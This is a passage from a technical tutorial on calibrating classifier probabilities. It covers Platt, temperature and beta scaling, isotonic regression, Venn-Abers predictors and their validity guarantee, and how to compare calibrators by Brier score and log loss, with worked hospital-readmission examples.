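The distortion is greatest near 0% and 100%. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and its probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With unlimited calibration data, the best sigmoid on the raw probabilities has a slope of about 5.2. It changes 80% only slightly, to 83%, but it turns 1% into 7% and 99% into 93%.

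The hospital model's predictions of 80%, 40% and 10% need to be corrected to 60%, 20% and 4%. Each correction multiplies the odds by 3/8, from 4 to 1.5, from 2/3 to 1/4 and from 1/9 to 1/24. On the log-odds scale, this is a slope of 1 and a shift of −0.98, so Platt scaling fits the hospital's data exactly when it uses log-odds as scores and raw outcomes as targets. With raw probabilities as scores, the best fit gives 61%, 18% and 5%, which is slightly too low for the middle group and slightly too high for the other two.

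When Platt scaling is applied to log-odds, a slope below 1 pulls probabilities towards the middle, which suits an overconfident model, and a slope above 1 pushes them outwards. Kull and colleagues give an example in which the right slope is known. Naive Bayes is a classifier that treats every input as separate evidence, so if the same informative input appears k times, it multiplies the log-odds by k. If both outcomes are equally common, two copies turn a true probability of 80% into 94%. A slope of 1/k corrects the error. People who recalibrate forecasts of world events sometimes choose a slope in advance instead of fitting one.

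Log-odds are infinite for probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so software has to move such values slightly before converting them. An analyst should also check whether a program fits the sigmoid to log-odds or to the classifier's raw output. The scikit-learn guide describes fitting it to whatever the classifier outputs, which for some models is a probability.

### Temperature scaling and beta calibration

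Temperature scaling keeps the slope and drops the intercept. It divides the log-odds by a number T, the temperature, which the analyst chooses to minimise the log loss on the calibration set. A temperature of 2 turns 94% into 80%, and 6% into 20%. Guo and colleagues proposed the method for overconfident neural networks, which usually choose among many classes. Such a network produces one number z per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by taking exp(z) for each class and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling replaces z with z/T for every class. The class with the highest probability stays the same, so the network's accuracy doesn't change.

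Two-class temperature scaling has no intercept, so it always leaves 50% at 50% and cannot move a probability from one side of 50% to the other. It therefore can't correct a model whose probabilities are all too high. The hospital would need a temperature of 3.4 to lower 80% to 60% and a different one, 0.29, to lower 40% to 20%.

Beta calibration, which Kull and colleagues proposed, adds a third parameter. They started from the objection that a probability can't follow a normal distribution, since it has to lie between 0 and 1. They assumed instead that the probabilities in each class follow a beta distribution, a flexible family on that range. The same use of Bayes' rule then gives

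ln(p / (1 − p)) = a ln q − b ln(1 − q) + c,

with a and b at least 0 so that the curve never falls. When a = b, this is Platt's curve on log-odds.

| Method | Corrected log-odds | Fitted parameters | Can leave q unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | ln(q / (1 − q)) / T | 1 | Yes |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | a ln(q / (1 − q)) + c | 2 | Yes |
| Platt scaling on raw probabilities | aq + c | 2 | No |
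| Beta calibration | a ln q − b ln(1 − q) + c | 3 | Yes |

The extra parameter helps when a model's errors differ between low and high probabilities. Suppose its low probabilities are right but its high ones are too high. Beta calibration with a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0 leaves 1% at 1%, lowers 50% to 41% and lowers 99% to 91%. Platt scaling on log-odds could give the same results at 1% and 99%, but only by lowering 50% to 24%.

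Kull and colleagues show two data sets on which Platt scaling of raw probabilities made both the log loss and the Brier score worse than no correction. In one, a naive Bayes model was already well calibrated. In the other, a boosted model gave probabilities that were too extreme, and the curve needed to correct them was steep at both ends and flat in the middle, the opposite of a sigmoid. Beta calibration improved the Brier score in both. Platt scaling on log-odds can also produce a curve of that shape when its slope is below 1, so these two failures are evidence against the raw-probability version in particular.

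### When the true curve is not a sigmoid

A larger calibration set makes the estimates of A and B more precise, but the fitted curve is still a sigmoid. If the true relation between score and probability has a different shape, some error remains however large the set is. Vovk and colleagues show this with support vector machines, the models for which Platt designed the method.

A support vector machine's training penalises a positive case by 1 − f if its score f is below 1, and a negative case by 1 + f if its score is above −1. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty for a score between −1 and 1 is

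p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 + f) = 1 + (1 − 2p)f.

If p is above 50%, this falls as f rises, so the best score is 1. If p is below 50%, the best score is −1. With enough data, and a machine flexible enough to fit any boundary, nearly all scores end up close to 1 or −1, so cases with true probabilities of 51% and 99% get almost the same score.

Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The cases with scores near 1 have an average probability of 75%, and those near −1 have an average of 25%. The best-fitting sigmoid passes through those two values. Its log loss is 0.811, using base-2 logarithms as Vovk and colleagues do, while a forecaster who knew every true probability would score 0.721. The corresponding Brier scores are 0.188 and 0.167.

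The lower figure is achievable only if the scores near 1 still differ slightly and rank the cases correctly. The true curve would then have two steep parts, one near −1 where the probability rises from 0 to 50% and another near 1 where it rises from 50% to 100%, whereas a sigmoid has only one. Vovk and colleagues see no obvious reason why isotonic regression couldn't reach 0.721, because it can fit any curve that never falls.

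If the scores became exactly equal, the gap would be grouping loss and no calibrator could close it. Some models come close to this. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, asked a small language model to rate its confidence in each of its answers. Its ratings took only eight values across 10,705 answers, so any correction based on them alone can produce at most eight different probabilities.

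## Isotonic regression and Venn-Abers calibration

Isotonic regression can fit curves that a sigmoid cannot. It assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability, so the fitted curve may rise or stay flat but may not fall. Among all such curves f, the method takes the one with the lowest squared error on the calibration set,

Σ (Y − f(s))².

The same curve also has the lowest log loss. It is always a step function, flat over stretches of scores with jumps between them. Ayer and four co-authors described the method in 1955, and Zadrozny and Elkan applied it to classifier outputs in 2002.

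### Pooling adjacent violators

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the curve. It sorts the calibration cases by score and puts each in its own block, except that cases with equal scores share a block. A block's value is the average outcome of its cases, where each outcome is 0 or 1. If a block has a higher value than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and recalculates the average. It repeats this until the values never fall from one block to the next.

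The six calibration cases used for Platt scaling have scores 1 to 6 and outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The outcome falls only once, from 1 at score 3 to 0 at score 4. Merging these two cases gives a block with the value 1/2, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1. Sometimes a merger creates a new fall. If the outcome at score 5 had been 0, the block of 1/2 would be followed by 0, and a second merger would give the cases at scores 3, 4 and 5 the value 1/3.

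The fit can also be read from a graph. Plotting the number of events so far against the number of cases so far gives the heights 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 in this example. The highest convex curve that stays on or below these points has slope 0 for the first two cases, 1/2 for the next two and 1 for the last two, and these slopes are the fitted probabilities. Once the cases are sorted, the computing time grows in proportion to their number.

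Each block's value is the share of its cases in which the event happened, so the calibration error on the calibration set is exactly zero. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, call this in-sample calibration. They show that only methods that sort the cases into bins and give each bin its average outcome have this property. They also stress that the property doesn't carry over to new cases.

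### Overfitting and outputs of 0 and 1

On the six calibration cases, isotonic regression has a Brier score of 0.083, and Platt's sigmoid with softened targets has 0.153. Isotonic regression has the lowest squared error on these cases of any curve that never falls, including any rising sigmoid, so its lower score is not evidence that it is the better method.

With few cases, the steps follow chance patterns in the outcomes, and the worst errors are usually at the ends. Isotonic regression gives probability 0 to every score below the lowest-scoring event, and probability 1 to every score above the highest-scoring non-event. In the example, four of the six cases get a 0 or a 1. A new case with a score of 7 also gets a 1, based on two cases.

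More data shrinks this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the event has a 50% chance in every case, whatever the score. Half the time, the lowest-scoring calibration case will be a non-event, and isotonic regression will then give probability 0 to any new case with a lower score. This happens as often with ten thousand calibration cases as with ten, although with ten thousand very few new cases will score that low.

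A single predicted probability of 0 or 1 that turns out wrong makes the log loss infinite. Vovk and colleagues point out that, under realistic conditions, this is almost certain to happen in a large enough test set. Vovk and Petej (2014), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, applied isotonic regression to six classifiers on nine data sets, fitting it on the classifiers' own training cases. The log loss was infinite in all 54 combinations. The Brier score is bounded, so it reveals the problem much less clearly. Predicted probabilities of 0 and 1 also cause trouble in estimates of treatment effects, which often divide by a probability.

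Analysts can limit the outputs to a range such as 1% to 99%, but the limits are arbitrary. A reviewer of the paper by Vovk and colleagues suggested adding two imaginary calibration cases, a non-event with an infinitely high score and an event with an infinitely low one. In the example, this would replace the fitted values 0 and 1 with 1/3 and 2/3.

### The Venn-Abers procedure

Venn-Abers calibration also adds an imaginary case, but places it at the score of the patient whose probability is being estimated. *Venn predictors and isotonic regression* (Vovk, 2012) introduced the idea after other researchers had found that isotonic regression could be poorly calibrated. "Venn" refers to Venn predictors, an older family of methods that give several probabilities at once, and "Abers" comes from the initials of the five researchers who wrote the 1955 paper.

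The version in common use is the inductive Venn-Abers predictor of Vovk and colleagues:

1. Split the data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the model on the training set.
3. Use the model to score the calibration cases.
4. When a new case arrives, compute its score s.
5. Add the new case to the calibration set as a non-event, fit isotonic regression, and read off the fitted value at s. This is p₀.
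6. Change the new case to an event, fit isotonic regression again, and read off the value at s. This is p₁.

The output is the pair (p₀, p₁), and p₀ is always the smaller of the two.

Suppose the new case in the example has a score of 3.5. If it is labeled a non-event, the outcomes at scores 3, 3.5 and 4 are 1, 0 and 0, and the algorithm merges all three into a block with value 1/3. If it is labeled an event, the outcomes are 1, 1 and 0, which merge into a block with value 2/3. The pair is therefore (1/3, 2/3).

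A new case with a score of 7 comes last. If it is an event, nothing needs merging and p₁ is 1. If it is a non-event, the algorithm merges it with the events at scores 5 and 6, so p₀ is 2/3. Isotonic regression alone gives 1 here, whereas the pair (2/3, 1) shows that a single non-event at this score would have cut the estimate by a third.

The calibration cases must be separate from the training cases. Vovk and Petej's original method had no separate calibration set and retrained the model twice for every new case, once with each possible label. They also tried a quicker version that trained the model once and calibrated it on its own training cases, but they found an example in which this fails badly. In the example, the model remembers its training cases and gives the top score to any case it has not seen. Half of all cases are events, but two-thirds of the training cases with the next-highest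 score are events. Every new case then gets a pair of about (2/3, 1), although only half of the new cases will be events.

Fitting twice for every new case would be slow, but Vovk and colleagues found a way to avoid it. The values of p₀ and p₁ change only when s passes one of the calibration scores, so a computer can work out all the possible pairs in advance. With k calibration cases, this takes time proportional to k log k, most of it for sorting. Each new case then needs only a lookup, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 calibration cases and about twenty for a million. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Venn-Abers calibration still raised the processor time for predictions by an average of 140%, compared with 47% for Platt scaling.

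### Merging the pair into one probability

Most uses need a single probability, so Vovk and Petej merge p₀ and p₁ into one value, p. If the event happens, p₁ was the value computed with the correct label, and if it doesn't, p₀ was. The regret of p is its loss minus the loss of the value computed with the correct label. Vovk and Petej choose p to minimize the larger of the two possible regrets, which is called a minimax choice.

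With the log loss, the regret is ln(p₁/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Raising p lowers the former and raises the latter, so the larger one is smallest when they are equal:

p₁/p = (1 − p₀)/(1 − p), which gives p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁).

With the Brier score, the two regrets are equal when

(1 − p)² − (1 − p₁)² = p² − p₀².

The p² terms cancel, which leaves

p = p₁ + (p₀² − p₁²)/2.

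If m is the midpoint of the pair, the same formula becomes p = m + (p₁ − p₀)(1/2 − m). The rule therefore shifts the midpoint towards 50%, and shifts it further when the pair is wider.

At a score of 3.5, both rules merge (1/3, 2/3) into 1/2. At a score of 7, the log-loss rule gives 1/(1/3 + 1) = 0.75 and the Brier rule gives 0.72.

| Score of new case | Isotonic regression | p₀ | p₁ | Merged, log-loss rule | Merged, Brier rule |
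|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3 or 4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The log-loss rule can reproduce Laplace's rule of succession, which Platt used to soften his targets. Suppose the new case joins a block of N calibration cases, of which a are events, and the block stays the same whichever label the new case gets. Then p₀ = a/(N + 1) and p₁ = (a + 1)/(N + 1), and the merged probability is (a + 1)/(N + 2), which is Laplace's estimate for that block. At a score of 7, the block has two cases, both events, so the estimate is 3/4.

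Neither rule gives 0 or 1, so the log loss is always finite. Vovk and colleagues prove that the log-loss rule stays within the range of Platt's two softened targets, here 0.2 to 0.8. Platt's curve exceeds that range at a score of 7.

This caution helps only if the true probabilities are not extreme. Suppose they lie on the flatter of the two sigmoids fitted to these six cases earlier, the one with softened targets. For new cases spread evenly over the scores 1 to 6, the log-loss rule has an expected Brier score of 0.210. Isotonic regression scores 0.256, worse than predicting 50% every time. If the true probabilities lie on the steeper sigmoid, fitted to the raw outcomes, isotonic regression does better, with 0.145 against 0.164 for the log-loss rule.

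### The cross version

The cross Venn-Abers predictor (CVAP), also from Vovk and colleagues, uses cross-validation so that every case serves for both training and calibration. The data are split into K parts, often five or ten, and each part in turn is the calibration set for a model trained on the others. A new case therefore gets K scores and K pairs of probabilities.

The minimax argument also works for K pairs together. Adding up the regrets over the pairs and setting the two totals equal gives

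p = GM(p₁)/(GM(1 − p₀) + GM(p₁)),

where GM is the geometric mean over the K pairs. This amounts to merging each pair separately and averaging the resulting log-odds. If two parts give (1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1), their merged probabilities are 0.50 and 0.75, and the combined one is 0.63. Under the Brier score, the combined probability is the ordinary average of the separately merged ones, here 0.61.

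CVAP depends less on the data split than the single-split version does, and it usually had lower losses in the experiments of Vovk and colleagues. It can also handle more than two classes. *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization* (2026) calibrates each class against all the others and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

### The validity theorem

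Isotonic regression has no exact guarantee for new cases. Venn-Abers calibration has one, but it applies to the pair.

**Theorem.** Let (P₀, P₁) be the pair for a new case with outcome Y, and suppose this case and all earlier ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Then there is a random variable S, equal to 0 or 1, such that E(Y | P_S) = P_S.

S is called the selector because it selects one member of the pair. The theorem states that the selected member is perfectly calibrated.

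The proof sets S equal to Y, so the selected member is the one computed with the correct label. This is the value that isotonic regression gives the new case when fitted to all k + 1 cases with their real outcomes.

Suppose we have a list of these k + 1 scores and outcomes but don't know which case is the new one. The order of the cases doesn't affect the fit, so the list determines every block and its value. All the cases come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the new one. If the selected member equals p, the new case is in a block with the value p. It is equally likely to be any case in that block, and the event happened in a share p of them, so the probability that Y = 1 is p. This is true for every possible list, so it is also true on average over all lists, which proves the theorem.

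The proof requires only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. They don't have to be fully independent.

The overall probability of the event therefore lies between the averages of P₀ and P₁. A Venn predictor sorts the cases into groups by a rule that ignores their order, and gives the share of events in the new case's group under each possible label. Vovk and Petej also proved a kind of converse, that any method that ignores the order of the cases and has this exact calibration must include the output of some Venn predictor.

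### Limits of the guarantee

The selector is the outcome the user is trying to predict, so nobody can tell which member of the pair is the calibrated one until the outcome is known. The guarantee is therefore of little use when the two members are far apart. For example, a forecaster who always gave the pair (0, 1) would satisfy the theorem, because selecting the member equal to Y gives a perfect forecast.

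The theorem doesn't cover the merged probability. For example, if six calibration cases all have the same score and the event has a 95% chance, the log-loss rule gives at most 7/8, even when all six are events, so the merged probability is always too low. No other merging rule could fix this in general, because no method can guarantee that a single probability is exactly calibrated without knowing the distribution. CVAP also gives a single probability, and the evidence for it is experimental.

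The theorem doesn't cover subgroups either. Suppose half of the hospital's patients with a score of 80% live alone, and 75% of those who live alone return, while 45% of the others do. A Venn-Abers pair based on this score will be near 60% for both groups.

The theorem also averages over all the calibration sets the hospital might have collected, but the hospital has only one. If readmissions happened to be unusually common in it, the pairs will be too high for every later patient, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

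Lastly, new cases must come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. A hospital that calibrates on summer patients has no guarantee in winter if readmission becomes more likely at the same score. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), a paper on predicting when drivers will change lanes, acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to its data but still uses the pairs to indicate uncertainty.

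### Does the interval contain the true probability?

In a common misreading, *Classifier Calibration at Scale* describes the pair as an interval that is "guaranteed to contain the true probability". *libconform v0.1.0* (2019), which describes a software library, makes a similar claim about Venn predictors in general. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024) argues that one end of the interval is the well-calibrated estimate if the outcome is negative and the other end is the well-calibrated estimate if it is positive, so the interval must contain the true probability because the outcome must be one or the other.

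A Venn-Abers interval need not contain a person's true probability, because a calibrated probability need not be the true probability of any particular case. Suppose that half of all people have a 10% chance of an event and half have a 90% chance, but the model gives everyone the same score. Isotonic regression then puts every case in one block. If 500 of 999 calibration cases are events, every new person gets the pair (0.500, 0.501). This interval misses everyone's true probability by about 40 percentage points.

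If "true probability" means the probability given the score, which here is 50% for everyone, the interval usually misses that too. The interval is only 0.001 wide, and it contains 0.5 only if 499 or 500 of the 999 calibration cases are events, which happens in about one calibration set in twenty.

The theorem still holds in this example. The selected member is 0.530 if either 530 calibration cases were events and the new case is not, or 529 were and the new case is. The odds of the first possibility to the second are 47 to 53, so the new case has a 53% chance of being an event given that the selected member is 0.530. But a user who sees the pair (0.530, 0.531) doesn't know which member will be selected, and the new case's chance of being an event given the score is still 50%.

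No other method could provide the guarantee with narrow intervals. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied intervals that contain a case's true probability at least, say, 90% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. She assumed that the recorded characteristics are detailed enough that no two cases are identical. If every case has a true probability of 50%, such intervals must average at least 0.9 in length, however large the sample.

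The reason is that two different situations can produce data that look the same if each case appears only once. In the first, every case has a 50% chance of being an event. In the second, half the cases are certain to be events and the other half are certain not to be, with no pattern to which is which. The intervals in the second situation must be wide, because they must usually contain the true probability and the data don't show whether it is 0 or 1. They must be just as wide in the first situation, because the data look the same. Venn-Abers pairs become narrow as the calibration set grows, so they cannot have this guarantee.

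In *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors*, Petej and Vovk (2026) note that covering the true expected outcome of each case is as hard as predicting the outcome itself, so they aim only to cover a calibrated value.

### What the width means

The width of the pair shows how much one more calibration case at that score could change the estimate. If the new case joins the same block of N calibration cases whichever label it gets, the width is 1/(N + 1), so a wide pair means few cases support the estimate. The pair can be wider when the label affects which cases the algorithm merges. At a score of 4.5 in the example, a non-event joins the cases at scores 3 and 4 and gets a value of 1/3, while an event stands alone and gets a value of 1.

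The pair's width is much smaller than the usual statistical error. With the 999 calibration cases above, the pair is 0.001 wide, but the observed share of events typically differs from the true 50% by about 0.016. A 95% confidence interval would be about 60 times as wide. The pair is also narrow no matter how much the true probabilities vary among people with the same score.

A wide pair can still be a useful warning. Vovk and Petej merge the pair only to compare Venn-Abers calibration with methods that give one probability, and they don't recommend merging in general because the width carries information about uncertainty. In *Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers*, Johansson, Löfström and Sönströd (2023) applied Venn-Abers calibration to a random forest, using a data set of 10,000 machine records, 339 of them failures. One record with an original probability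 of 92% got the pair (0.97, 1.00), and another at 46% got (0.41, 0.70). The second record's outcome is hard to predict because the probability is near 50%, and the probability itself is in doubt because the pair is wide. An engineer might treat that machine differently from one with a pair of (0.54, 0.55), although the merged probabilities are about the same.

### Other outcomes and losses

Little in the proof of the theorem is specific to yes-or-no events. Van der Laan and Alaa (2025) extend the method to other outcomes, such as costs or waiting times, and to other losses in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*. They call a prediction calibrated for a given loss if no transformation of the prediction would lower its expected loss. For squared error, this means that cases with a predicted cost of £500 cost £500 on average. For a loss used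 to assess predictions of the 90th percentile, it means that 90% of the cases with a given prediction have outcomes at or below it.

The procedure adds the new case to the calibration set with each possible outcome in turn, refits isotonic regression for the chosen loss each time, and collects the predictions into a set. By the same argument as before, the prediction made using the real outcome is exactly calibrated, provided the cases are exchangeable and a variance is finite. Nobody knows in advance which prediction that is.

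This exact guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. Van der Laan and Alaa add an approximate guarantee for the particular calibration set the analyst has. If the cases are independent and the loss is smooth and bounded, the squared calibration error of each fitted curve shrinks at a rate of n^(−2/3), where n is the number of calibration cases. Using eight times as many cases therefore reduces the bound on the error to roughly a quarter. The set of predictions also narrows towards a single value as n grows.

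A variant of the method also partly solves the subgroup problem. If the analyst names the subgroups in advance, it gives a set of predictions that includes one with an average error of zero in each subgroup. This is weaker than calibration at every predicted value within each subgroup, and the set can be wide when data are scarce. Tests on six data sets used outcomes rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and a flexible set of adjustments to the features in place of simple subgroups. The average width of the set was 0.009 with 4,354 calibration cases and 18 features. With 797 cases and 101 features it was 0.665, about two-thirds of the possible range.

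The same approach can produce prediction intervals, which are meant to contain the outcome itself. Van der Laan and Alaa used Venn-Abers calibration on the same six data sets to build intervals designed to contain 90% of outcomes. The intervals did so on all six, whereas uncalibrated intervals contained between 71% and 86%.

A continuous outcome has infinitely many possible values, so isotonic regression can't be fitted for each one. If the outcome has known limits, Petej and Vovk fit it only twice, once with the new case set to the lower limit and once with it set to the upper limit. Without known limits, the interval would stretch from minus infinity to infinity, so they move the most extreme outcomes into the range of the calibration data. Their guarantee then applies to the new case's adjusted outcome, which equals the real outcome at least 99.8% of the time when there are 999 calibration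 cases.

Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel instead try only the outcomes inside a prediction interval, which contains the real outcome with a chosen probability such as 95%. The resulting range contains a calibrated prediction with at least that probability.

Petej and Vovk also merged their intervals into single predictions and compared them with those of standard regression methods. The merged predictions were somewhat more accurate with large training sets, but the gain was less than they had hoped and disappeared with smaller training sets.

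## Choosing a calibration method by its Brier score

An analyst who tries several calibrators and keeps the one with the lowest Brier score relies on three premises:

1. A lower score on the test cases indicates a lower expected score.
2. A lower expected score means probabilities closer to the truth.
3. Probabilities closer to the truth give better results.

Whether closer probabilities give better results depends on how people use them. The other two premises are statistical, and the algebra of the Brier score already supports premise 2 for forecasts of the same cases.

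### What a correction can improve

More can be said when the forecasts being compared are corrections of a single model. In CalArena, Berta and colleagues judge a calibrator by its post-hoc improvement, which is the model's expected Brier score before the correction minus its expected score afterwards. A positive value means that the correction helped. Since the Brier score is the sum of calibration error and refinement error,

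post-hoc improvement = fall in calibration error − rise in refinement error.

No correction can lower a model's refinement error. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that this error is the lowest expected score that any correction of the model's output could reach. Applying a calibrator and then the best further correction amounts to a single correction of the original output, so it can't achieve a lower expected score than the best single correction. The refinement error after calibration is therefore at least as high as before. It stays the same if the calibrator never gives two different outputs the same probability, because a further correction could then undo the calibration.

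So if a calibrator lowers the expected Brier score, it must lower the calibration error by at least as much. In the hospital example, we can treat the observed readmission rates as the true ones and compare three calibrators. The first gives each group its own rate, the second gives the two higher groups their combined rate of 36%, and the third gives everyone the base rate.

| Calibrator | Probabilities | ECE | Refinement error | Brier score | Post-hoc improvement |
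|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 40%, 10% | 0.13 | 0.115 | 0.137 | 0 |
| Group rates | 60%, 20%, 4% | 0 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.022 |
| Two groups merged | 36%, 36%, 4% | 0 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.003 |
| Base rate | 20%, 20%, 20% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | −0.023 |

The table also shows that the forecast with the lower Brier score isn't always better calibrated, since the uncorrected model has a lower Brier score than the base rate but a higher calibration error. Platt scaling gives different scores different probabilities unless its fitted slope is zero. Venn-Abers calibration gives the same probability to whole ranges of scores, so part of any difference between the two methods' Brier scores may be refinement error. The method with the lower expected Brier score is still closer to the true probabilities.

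The same reasoning applies to choosing a model. A calibrated rival with a Brier score of 0.130 would beat the hospital's uncorrected model but lose to the corrected one. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues found that calibration error and refinement error are lowest at different stages of training. They recommend stopping training when the score after temperature scaling is lowest, then correcting the probabilities.

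### Why not choose by calibration error?

All three corrections in the table have an ECE of zero, so the ECE alone gives no reason to prefer the group rates to the base rate.

With real test data, always predicting the base rate would often give a lower ECE than predicting the true probabilities. Suppose 1,000 cases have true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the analyst uses ten bins. A forecaster who knew every true probability would have an average ECE of about 0.03, because chance moves the observed share in each bin of roughly 100 cases. A forecaster who always said 50%, the base rate, would put all 1,000 cases in one bin and have an average ECE of about 0.013. The first forecaster has the better expected Brier score, 0.167 compared with 0.25. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), predicting the base rate outscores predicting the true probabilities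 in this way on every known measure of calibration error, however large the sample.

In CalArena's largest set of experiments, with 832 pairs of models and data sets, histogram binning with ten bins of equal numbers of predictions had the best average ECE of the 20 options but the worst average Brier score. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) shows that trivial corrections can look state-of-the-art when a paper reports only calibration error and accuracy.

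Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, conclude that developers should use calibration measures to diagnose a model but not to rank models. They argue that reporting accuracy alongside calibration error doesn't settle which system is better, because one may be more accurate and the other better calibrated. For diagnosis, they recommend measuring how much a correction lowers the expected score, which is the same quantity as the post-hoc improvement. This can understate the calibration error, because a sigmoid that fits badly leaves some of the error uncorrected.

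### How many test cases it takes

An expected score is an average over all future cases, and the analyst has only a sample. Suppose every case has true probability p, one calibrator says p, and another says p + d. On each case, the wrong calibrator's cost exceeds the right one's by

(p + d − Y)² − (p − Y)² = d² + 2d(p − Y).

The average of Y is p, so the expected excess is d². Its standard deviation is 2d√(p(1 − p)), so the average over n cases has a standard error of 2d√(p(1 − p)/n). The expected excess equals two standard errors when

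n = 16p(1 − p)/d².

| Difference d, with p = 30% | Difference in expected Brier score | Cases needed | Chance that the right calibrator wins on 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.0100 | 336 | 97% |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 1,344 | 83% |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 8,400 | 65% |
| 1 point | 0.0001 | 33,600 | 57% |

Suppose the correct probability is 30%, and one calibrator predicts 30% while another predicts 32%. The wrong calibrator gets a better Brier score whenever events make up more than 31% of the test cases, which happens about a third of the time with 300 cases. With 8,400 cases, the right calibrator would score better 98% of the time, but a 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores would exclude zero in only about half of such samples. Raising that to 80% takes about twice as many cases.

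Detecting the same proportional error takes more cases when the event is rare. If the true probability is 1% and a calibrator overstates it by a fifth, the formula gives 39,600 cases. If the true probability is 30% and two calibrators predict 28% and 32%, the Brier score can't distinguish them with any sample size, because their errors are equally large and their expected scores are therefore the same.

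Hoessly cites a review of clinical prediction models in which the median sample had 1,250 people and a quarter of the samples had 353 or fewer. At a true probability of 30%, 1,250 cases are enough to distinguish calibrators that differ by about 5 percentage points, and 353 cases are enough for those that differ by about 10. Premise 1 is therefore weak when calibrators give similar predictions, as they often do in practice. However, choosing the wrong one of two calibrators that are 2 points apart raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0004.

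These figures apply when both calibrators are scored on the same cases, so most of the chance variation cancels out. A single Brier score varies far more than the difference between two scores on the same cases. In Hoessly's simulations with evenly spread risks, predictions equal to the true risks scored between 0.144 and 0.190 in 95% of samples of 300 people. If the analyst tested the 30% and 32% calibrators on separate samples, each sample would need about 1.5 million cases instead of 8,400.

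### A procedure for choosing

A sound comparison therefore uses paired differences on cases that played no part in fitting the calibrators:

1. List the candidates in advance, and include "no correction" among them.
2. Fit the candidates on a calibration set and score them on separate cases. If data are scarce, use cross-validation on the calibration set instead.
3. For each case, subtract the corrected probability's squared error from the original probability's squared error. The average of these differences estimates the post-hoc improvement, and their standard deviation divided by √n gives its standard error. Compare two calibrators in the same way.
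4. If a difference is less than about two standard errors, treat the contest as undecided and keep the simpler option.
5. Refit the chosen calibrator on all the calibration cases, and report its score on a test set that has not been used before.

Comparing calibrators on separate cases removes the unfair advantage that isotonic regression has on the cases used to fit it. A fresh test set is needed to score the chosen calibrator because the lowest of several measured scores is usually too low by chance. If ten calibrators were equally good and their measured scores varied independently, the lowest score would be about 1.5 standard errors too low on average. When the data contain several records for each patient, the analyst should keep all of a patient's records in the same part of the split and calculate the standard error using patients as the unit. With cross-validation, the standard error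 is only approximate, because the fitted curves share most of their data.

"No correction" belongs on the list because calibration can make probabilities worse. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that logistic calibration will "decalibrate" a classifier that is already calibrated. Even when it is fitted to log-odds, Platt scaling will shift such a classifier's probabilities slightly at random if the calibration set is small.

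### Brier score or log loss?

Both scores are strictly proper, but they can disagree about two calibrators that are both wrong. If the true probability is p and the forecast q is close to it, the forecast's expected log loss exceeds the minimum by about

(q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)),

while its expected Brier score exceeds the minimum by (q − p)². An error of a tenth of a percentage point therefore costs the same Brier score everywhere, but about 25 times as much log loss at 1% as at 50%.

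The difference matters most for rare events. Suppose a disease has a true probability of 1%, one calibrator predicts 2%, and another predicts 0.1%. The 0.1% prediction has a slightly better expected Brier score, exceeding that of the true probability by 0.00008 against 0.00010 for the 2% prediction. The 2% prediction has a clearly better expected log loss, with an excess of 0.003 against 0.014. Among 10,000 people, 100 would have the disease, and the calibrators would predict 200 and 10 cases, so most people planning a clinic would prefer the 2% prediction.

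The log loss doesn't solve the problem of small samples. When all cases have the same true probability p and d is small, it requires 16p(1 − p)/d² cases, the same number as the Brier score.

Berta and colleagues made the Brier score CalArena's main measure because the log loss is infinite when a calibrator gives a probability of 0 to something that then happens. Such a prediction is a real fault, and the Brier score penalizes it by at most 1. Under the log loss, one such case makes the whole average infinite, so the other cases no longer count, and two calibrators with infinite losses can't be ranked. Software often avoids this by replacing 0 with a tiny number, but the result then depends on which number it uses. In a test set of 1,000 cases, one wrong zero adds 0.035 to the average log loss if the software substitutes 10⁻¹⁵, and 0.016 if it substitutes 10⁻⁷. In CalArena's 832 experiments,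 isotonic regression improved the Brier score by 0.002 on average but made the log loss worse by 0.16.

Platt scaling and merged Venn-Abers probabilities never equal 0 or 1, so their log loss is always finite, which removes one reason to avoid it when choosing between them. The two scores can still favor different methods. In the same experiments, Platt scaling on log-odds was ahead by 0.0002 in Brier score, and Venn-Abers calibration was ahead by 0.005 in log loss. Both differences were small compared with the variation between data sets. An analyst can reasonably calculate both scores and, if they favor different methods, look at the forecasts near 0 and 1.

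### A balanced score that penalised calibration

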